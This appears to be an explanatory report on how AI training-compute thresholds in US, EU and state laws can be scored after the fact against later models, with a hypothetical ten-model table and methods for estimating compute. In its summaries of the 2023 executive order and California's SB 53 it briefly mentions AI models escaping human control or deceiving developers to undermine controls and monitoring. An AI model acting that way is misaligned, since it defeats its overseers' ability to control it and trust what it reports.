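# Testing past AI capability thresholds against how later models behaved

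## What a threshold is and how it can be tested afterwards

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have used thresholds to separate the few AI models that might cause large-scale harm from the many that almost certainly will not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more regulatory scrutiny. Thresholds are common in other fields. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Most risks rise gradually, but a rule needs a cutoff, and regulators usually have to base it on something they can measure.

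The people who set AI thresholds also had to guess. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, so that threshold rested on expectations about models nobody had yet built. Many such models now exist, so those expectations can be checked. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, recommends that regulators do this because they can learn much from "retrospective ex post analysis" of old and current thresholds.

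### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting those numbers to improve its outputs. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as an addition or a multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

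Total compute, counted in FLOP, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would take roughly a thousand of these chips running at full speed for a year.

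Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* describes a supercomputer that performs about 10^18 calculations per second. If all 8 billion people on earth did one calculation a second, they would need four years to match one second of that machine's work. A training run of 10^25 FLOP equals ten million seconds of its work, which would take the same people about 40 million years. The American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times higher.

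Anyone testing a compute threshold first has to fix the method of counting, because the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on what is counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a huge body of general data. When they wrote, fine-tuning, the smaller rounds of training that follow, usually added about 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. The choice seldom mattered in 2024, but it matters more now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, since developers have moved so much computation into later stages of training and into running the finished model.

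### Compute, capability and harm

A threshold can be based on training compute or on other quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold and gives each a different purpose.

A compute threshold is suitable as a first filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look and perhaps some precautions in the meantime, such as better security against theft. On this view, it should not be used to decide whether a company may release a model.

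A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches that ability, the company must add protections or stop. Capability is more closely tied to the danger than compute is, and Koessler and colleagues regard it as the best available trigger for safeguards.

A risk threshold sets directly how much risk is too much, as a likelihood combined with a severity. Safety engineers have worked this way for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable for a plant, and anything under one in a million as broadly acceptable. For AI this would be the ideal test of acceptable risk, but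 Koessler and colleagues think the estimates are still far too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They would instead have a company choose a tolerable level of risk, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm, and set its capability threshold where the estimated risk becomes too high.

Laws and company policies often use harm thresholds, which specify the severity of a harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but not its likelihood. A harm threshold is useful for defining a catastrophe or an incident that a developer must report. No one can use it to judge in advance whether a given model is safe enough to release, because it doesn't include a probability.

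Koessler and colleagues also noticed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm much more than how likely that harm was. Many models that cross a threshold set this way will never hurt anyone, even if every judgement about their abilities is right.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute seems an odd choice because, of the three, it is the least directly related to harm. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend its use mostly on practical grounds.

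A developer can calculate training compute as a single number, either from the model's design and the amount of data or from hardware records. Capability is harder to measure, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, different tests of the same skill give conflicting results, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

Companies also estimate the computation for a large run before it begins, because the run will occupy thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training itself, whereas a capability score is available only once there is a model to test.

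Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute a developer has used. Companies that rent out chips know how many chip-hours a customer has used, and they can confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or design. In practice, this mostly hasn't been done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looked at three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

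Finally, compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and leaving out salaries and experiments. A threshold in that range exempts university groups and most start-ups, but it exempts fewer of them each year because the computation a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every two years.

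None of this would matter if compute had nothing to do with danger. The link runs through what researchers call scaling laws: with more training compute, a model's loss, meaning the error in its predictions, falls in a fairly regular way. Lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. This is also why the line is hard to dodge. With methods held fixed, a developer who cuts the computation gets a weaker model. (Methods do not stay fixed, and better algorithms slowly wear the line down.)

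But every step in that chain is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Abilities can jump while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Some worrying models are also small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents.

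Heim and Koessler propose that the weight of an obligation should match the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The tests are slower but more informative, and their results should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

Later writers have mostly accepted the filter and argued about how much longer it will work. The California working group concluded that nobody should use training compute alone and that, if regulators use it at all, it may serve best as a cheap initial screen. The main new worry is inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question, because developers can now get better answers by letting a model work for longer. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from Heim and Koessler's own institute, warns that the assumptions behind training-compute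 thresholds may be breaking down. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is less pessimistic. In its data, extra inference brings diminishing returns, and a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of 10 needs roughly 25 times as much inference to compensate. Developers could therefore stay under a training threshold by using more inference, but it would be expensive. *Beyond Training* (2026) still calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen, but notes that no existing regime attaches any duty to inference.

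### How a line becomes a prediction

A rule that developers must report models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rests on an implicit prediction that models above that line are much more likely to have dangerous abilities than models below it. Once models on both sides of the line exist, researchers can test the prediction by comparing their abilities.

Weather forecasters have long experience with this kind of scoring. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* sets it out for flood warnings, where each occasion has one of four outcomes, and the scheme carries over directly:

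- a **hit** is a model above the line that turned out dangerous in the way the rule-makers feared;
- a **miss** is a model below the line that turned out dangerous in that way;
- a **false alarm** is a model above the line that did not;
- a **correct pass** is a model below the line that did not.

Two fractions are the main measures of how well a threshold worked. The hit rate is the fraction of dangerous models that were above the threshold. The false alarm ratio is the fraction of models above the threshold that were not dangerous.

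The obvious alternative, the percentage of correct calls, can be badly misleading when the event is rare. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) gives the standard example. In the 1880s Sergeant John Finley of the US Army issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would form. He had 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, and claimed to be 96.6% correct. A critic replied that Finley would have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Finley's hit rate was only 55%. Dangerous AI models are rare too, so a threshold too high for any model to reach would be correct nearly always, even though it missed every dangerous model.

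### Ten invented models

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP because it fears models that can break into well-defended computer networks unaided. Some years later, there are ten hypothetical models to test it against. Harm here means a serious break-in that the model carried out.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Has the ability? | Outcome on capability | Did the harm? | Outcome on harm |
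|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Hit | No | False alarm |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Hit | Yes | Hit |
| C | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Hit | No | False alarm |
| D | 3 × 10^25 | No | False alarm | No | False alarm |
| E | 2 × 10^25 | No | False alarm | No | False alarm |
| F | 8 × 10^24 | Yes | Miss | Yes | Miss |
| G | 5 × 10^24 | No | Correct pass | No | Correct pass |
| H | 2 × 10^24 | No | Correct pass | No | Correct pass |
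| I | 7 × 10^23 | No | Correct pass | No | Correct pass |
| J | 1 × 10^23 | No | Correct pass | No | Correct pass |

The threshold predicts capability reasonably well. Three of the four capable models are above it, a hit rate of 75%, but two of the five models above it are false alarms. It classifies seven of the ten models correctly.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 eliminates the misses, but false alarms rise to four and only six calls are right. Raising it to 10^26 eliminates the false alarms, but two capable models fall below it, and eight calls are right. The share of correct calls therefore rises even as the threshold lets more dangerous models through. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Stephenson observes that failing to forecast a tornado generally does more damage than forecasting one that never comes. The same presumably holds for a first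 filter, where a false alarm means some paperwork and a round of testing for a company, and a miss means that the regulator may not examine the model at all.

The last two columns show whether models above the line caused the harm. By this measure the same line, applied to the same models, does much worse, with one hit, one miss and four false alarms. Model C may have stayed inside the company that built it. Model A may have had strong safeguards because it crossed the line, in which case the "false alarm" is the rule working as intended. The same problem is well known in medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes software that warns of a dangerous fall in a patient's blood pressure. Staff give fluids and drugs, the pressure holds, and the warning then looks mistaken in the data.

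So the two tests need separate scores. The capability test is fairer for a compute threshold because Heim and Koessler claimed only that such a threshold would find models worth examining. The harm test shows whether regulators were examining the right models, but its result also depends on the quality of the safeguards, the number of people trying to misuse each model, and luck.

Testing a company's own capability threshold can easily become circular. The company declares that a model has crossed the threshold because its tests showed the ability, so those tests cannot also confirm that the declaration was right. Confirmation has to come from elsewhere, such as outside evaluators, later experiments with real users, or the model's behavior after release. Harm thresholds define how bad an event must be to count as a "yes" in the harm column.

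Real data will also be less complete than the table. Regulators and evaluators look hardest at models above the line, so an able model below it may be recorded as a correct pass only because nobody tested it. The numbers are small too. Stephenson's significance test needs more than five cases in each of the four boxes, and none of the boxes for the ten invented models has that many. For small samples he suggests adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss before calculating the hit rate, which would reduce the 75% above to 67%. The hit rate on the harm test is based on only two models, so a break-in by one more model below the line would lower it from a half to a third.

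## Listing the legal thresholds and what each one predicted

A test of past legal thresholds should cover seven instruments: one executive order, one EU regulation, one federal export rule and four state bills, three of which became law. Most use a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations in Europe or 10^26 in the United States. The conditions and duties attached to these thresholds differ, so the same model can be a hit under one instrument and a miss under another.

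| Instrument | Date | Line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force August 2024, duties from August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP, which a developer may rebut | In force |
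| California SB 1047 | August 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million; or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | January 2025 | Weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations | Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
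| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 2025, amended 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | "Large frontier developers" | Takes effect January 2027 |

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 targeted the "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order listed three dangers. Such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also find software flaws and exploit them automatically against many targets, or escape human control through deception. Later laws cover the same three dangers, so they are a sensible basis for deciding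 which models had the abilities a threshold was meant to catch.

The definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, so a tester should also disregard those safeguards when judging capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon counts as a hit, even if filters stop it from doing so for ordinary users.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government what training it planned, who possessed the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how it protected them from theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. The reporting duty did not require a company to delay a release.

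The order set provisional thresholds and required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The rule included integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, so that companies could not avoid reporting by using them in place of floating-point operations.

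For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for general models. Its drafters evidently expected specialized models to become dangerous at a much smaller scale.

The cluster threshold applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or a little over three weeks at half speed. The threshold identified places where someone could train a reportable model. It made no prediction about any particular model, so a tester cannot score it as right or wrong, but it can help them find unannounced training runs.

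Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must amend this threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with technical change.

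An EU law begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists dangers much like those in the American order: easier access to weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and unintended loss of control. The legal definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives the reasoning behind the number. Legislators regarded compute as one of several approximations of capability and called 10^25 an "initial threshold". They wrote that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated risk. By that standard, the 10^25 threshold should be able to pass the kind of test described here.

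A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a planned model will meet it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July 2025 on how it would apply these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

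High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission's guidelines do not treat this level as fixed, which complicates the test. A model trained in 2023 could be in the class at first and outside it three years later with the same abilities.

That leaves a tester with two definitions of danger. Under the relative definition, the threshold correctly flags a model trained with more than 10^25 operations if that model was among the most advanced of its time. Under the absolute definition, the flag is correct if the model could do some particular dangerous thing, such as give a novice real help with a weapon. A score means very little unless it states which definition it uses, because results under the two can move in opposite directions. As the largest training runs grow, more models above 10^25 fall behind the leaders, so false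 alarms rise under the relative definition. Better algorithms also make a 10^25 model more capable each year, which should reduce false alarms under the absolute definition.

Developers can contest the presumption but carry the burden of proof. They may offer benchmark results, the size of the model or details of its training to show that it is not among the most advanced. They may not argue that safeguards have made it safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. These procedures let the Commission correct individual false alarms and misses.

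### What the EU counts toward 10^25

For large language models of the usual dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. A developer can also estimate C from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached.

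The compute count includes generating private artificial data, even samples the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The count excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the generation of publicly available artificial data.

The compute used to train a "parent" model also doesn't count in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company distills a very large model into one with 20 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens of data. The formula gives the smaller model 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. If that model turns out to be dangerous, it is a miss under this rule, though it might have been a hit if the Commission had counted the parent's training.

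The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be above or below the threshold. The tester should label models in that range "uncertain" and check whether the final score depends on them.

Two other compute thresholds in the EU rules concern how general a model is and who is responsible for it, not how dangerous it is, so the later scoring can leave them out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, will normally count as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

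### On either side of GPT-4

Neither the order nor Recital 111 gives a reason for its number, but the models of the time suggest what each threshold would have meant in practice. When Biden signed the order, the largest known model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra followed in December 2023, the month EU negotiators settled the AI Act, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

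The European threshold was therefore at the frontier, at about half of GPT-4's training compute, and covered models that already existed. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's compute, which was more than any model was then known to have used.

The EU presumed that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra already carried systemic risk, while the American order exempted them from reporting, on the expectation that any danger would begin with a later generation. If models of that size could do the dangerous things on the list, they count as hits for the EU and misses for the United States. If they could not, they count as false alarms for the EU under the absolute definition, and the United States was right to wait. Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations are the most useful for comparing the two thresholds, because they are the only ones the thresholds classify differently.

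### California's first bill and its veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) adopted the American 10^26 threshold but covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing.

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would have set the effective threshold. If the price of computation halves every two years, that threshold rises to about 2.9 × 10^26 after two years and 5.7 × 10^26 after four. If market prices were higher than Heim and Koessler assumed, the cost condition would have begun to set the threshold later. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations by regulation, but the bill fixed the dollar amount, apart from adjustments for inflation.

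The bill set a second threshold for modified models. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A model with less fine-tuning would generally have been a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have had to consider its risks when testing. A tester following the bill would therefore count harm from a lightly modified copy as a correct prediction about the original model.

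The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill's definitions put no number on "mass casualties", so two testers could disagree about whether the same event qualified.

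The bill would have required much more than a report to the government. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, the means to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. It would also have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These duties go well beyond the light, reversible ones that Heim and Koessler thought suitable for a crude measure like compute, although the release ban depended on a judgement about risk as well as on the compute threshold.

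Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should act before a catastrophe but objected to regulating models by size and cost. He argued that this approach could miss dangerous models, since "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and would give the public a false sense of security. He also argued that it would cause false alarms, because the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

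The prediction about smaller models deserves a test as much as the bill does, but it is too weak as worded, because it contains the word "may" and a single dangerous small model would confirm it. A stricter version is that the most dangerous models below the threshold will be as dangerous as the most dangerous models above it. Rates of danger are a poor measure because far more models fall below the threshold. If 3 of 20 models above it and 3 of 2,000 below it were dangerous, the rates would be 15% and 0.15%, yet a regulator who looked only above the threshold would miss half the dangerous models.

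"Smaller" also needs a definition. A general model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have fallen below SB 1047's threshold, but in 2024 it would have been among the largest in the world. If it proved dangerous, that would show that the threshold was slightly too high, but it would hardly support the view that size is the wrong thing to measure. A dangerous model at 10^23 would be much better evidence for Newsom's view, so a tester should record how far below the threshold each dangerous model was and whether it was specialized. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that produced toxic molecules, fits Newsom's description well, and the executive order's lower threshold for biology already partly reflected the same argument.

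### The export rule

The Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, limited exports of the most powerful models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, explains that the department's export-control bureau, BIS, considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. BIS therefore required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations.

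Accounts differ slightly on the exact boundary. Perkins Coie describes it as "more than" 10^26, while the National Law Review quotes the rule as "10^26 or more". A model is unlikely to fall exactly on that number, but a tester should still copy the wording from the legal text.

The exemptions matter far more. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule left out every model with openly available weights. It also left out any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would have risen whenever someone released a better open model, so testing it requires comparing each closed model with the best open model available on the same date. The exemption of a dangerous open model is not evidence that the department thought it harmless, because an export licence does little to control weights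 that anyone can download.

Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives 15 May 2025 as the main compliance date for the Diffusion rule. Two days before that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The department sent a final rule rescinding parts of the Diffusion rule for White House review in February 2026 but pulled it back in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. At that point the government had abandoned the Diffusion rule without formally repealing it, though people often call it withdrawn.

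### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost condition. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards a model for good results) count toward the total compute. Legislators also partly accepted the governor's argument, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks "in the future" and may then need more legislation.

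Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that includes the capability thresholds they use. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

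For anyone gathering evidence of harm, the more important definition is that of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
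- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only deception can qualify as a reportable incident before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. If a model broke into a company's network, injured nobody and caused $10 million in damage, the developer would have nothing to report unless the deception clause applied. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that legislators narrowed earlier drafts by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered, so only a new law can change the threshold. Instead, the Department of Technology must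 send the legislature recommendations each year from January 2027.

These choices will distort the official record. Developers must report incidents involving models above 10^26, but reporting is voluntary for models below it. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymized totals. A low count of incidents below the line could mean that small models are safe or that nobody reported their incidents, so the state's data cannot settle Newsom's question.

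New York and Illinois followed California. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It describes Illinois's SB 315 as a similar law, but a tester should take the definitions from the Illinois act rather than assume they match California's. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Neither law has taken effect, so neither can yet have changed how a company handles its models.

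### The predictions in testable form

None of these laws states its prediction in a testable form. The predictions below are reconstructed from each law's definitions and stated aims, and the law's supporters might word them differently.

| Line | Implied prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 10^26 | The three dangerous abilities will appear first in models above this line | Capable models below it |
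| Executive order, 10^23 for biology | Models trained mainly on biological sequences can be dangerous at a thousandth of the general compute | Many models above it with no dangerous ability, or dangerous ones below it |
| EU, 10^25 | A model above this line is normally among the most advanced of its time and carries systemic risk | Ordinary models above it, or leading models below it |
| SB 1047, 10^26 and $100 million | Critical harm will come from very large and expensive models, or from modified copies of them | Critical harm from small or cheap models |
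| SB 1047, fine-tuning | It takes a lot of further training to turn a covered model into a new source of danger | Cheap fine-tuning that adds a dangerous ability |
| Diffusion rule, 10^26 | Closed models above this line that beat the best open model are the ones worth keeping from rivals | Closed models below the line that also beat the best open model |
| SB 53, 10^26 | For now, catastrophic risk comes mainly from models above this line | Catastrophic risk from models below it |
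| Newsom's veto | Models below SB 1047's line can be as dangerous as those above it | A long record in which the worst models below the line are much less dangerous |

### Dead lines and extra conditions

A threshold that a governor vetoed or a president revoked can still be used in the capability test, because whether models above 10^26 have dangerous abilities does not depend on whether the number was ever law. For the harm test, a threshold that never took effect has an advantage, because SB 1047 could not directly have prompted safeguards that prevented harm and made a correct prediction look like a false alarm. That advantage is limited, since a company with models above 10^26 may have been following the executive order, SB 53 or its own safety policy at the time.

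Several laws also share the 10^26 threshold, so scoring each law separately and adding up the results would count the same models repeatedly. It makes more sense to score 10^26 once, then add each law's conditions and see which models are classified differently.

The cost and revenue conditions can only remove models from coverage. A dangerous model that drops out goes from a hit to a miss, and a harmless one goes from a false alarm to a correct pass. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue trained a dangerous model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the model would be a hit for the compute threshold alone and for SB 53's basic reporting duty, but a miss for the same law's requirement to publish a safety framework. Revenue helps to decide which companies can afford a heavy duty, but it has little to do with what a model can do. The compute threshold alone is therefore the better test of whether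 compute predicts danger, while the full set of conditions tests whether the law would have reached the right developers.

The test period also matters. Models trained while a law was in force show how it worked in practice, but the executive order was in force for less than 15 months. Including later models gives a much larger sample, but it tests the order's original number on models it was never meant to cover unchanged, because the Secretary of Commerce was expected to update it. A fair approach is to score each threshold separately for models released in its first year, its second year and so on. A threshold that did well at first and badly later was a reasonable choice that then needed changing, while one that did badly from the start was wrong for the first models it had to classify.

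## Finding which models crossed the legal compute lines

To score a threshold year by year, a tester needs a training-compute figure for every model. Most leading developers keep theirs secret, so outsiders have to estimate. Some estimates are based on figures the developer published, but others could be wrong by a factor of five, so the tester should record the method and likely error next to each number.

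### Estimating from the model's design

The most dependable method is the formula in the European Commission's guidelines, 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires per training token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training data:

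6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. Only these "active" parameters do any arithmetic, so only they belong in the formula:

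6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This puts DeepSeek-V3 at about a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over the threshold.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage, but this is usually small next to the 30% error the Commission accepts. Wrong inputs cause larger errors. For example, the token count has to include repeats, so a model trained on the same trillion tokens three times has processed three trillion.

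### Estimating from the hardware

Some developers reveal their chips but not the size of their model. In that case:

compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach. It is below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a range of 20–60%, based on past training runs.

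Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and between 1.7 and 5.1 × 10^25 at 20% to 60%. Despite this threefold uncertainty, the tester can tell that the model crossed the European line of 10^25 but not the American line of 10^26. With four times as many chips, the range would be 6.8 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26, and the tester couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the American line.

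Mixing number formats can also distort a compute estimate. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50% utilisation of its 16-bit peak is the same speed as 25% utilisation of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by the 16-bit utilisation gives double the true figure. The laws don't adjust for format. SB 53's definition, as the National Law Review gives it, covers "integer or floating-point operations", so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

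Hardware records may also include failed runs and evaluations, which the EU leaves out. Where both methods are possible, we can use each to check the other. For instance, at 40% utilisation, Llama 3.1 405B should have needed roughly 27 million H100-hours. A reported total far from that would mean one of the inputs was wrong.

Training compute can be estimated from a model's training budget when hardware records are unavailable. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. The range is almost tenfold, but it fits between the two thresholds.

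### Inferring compute from test scores

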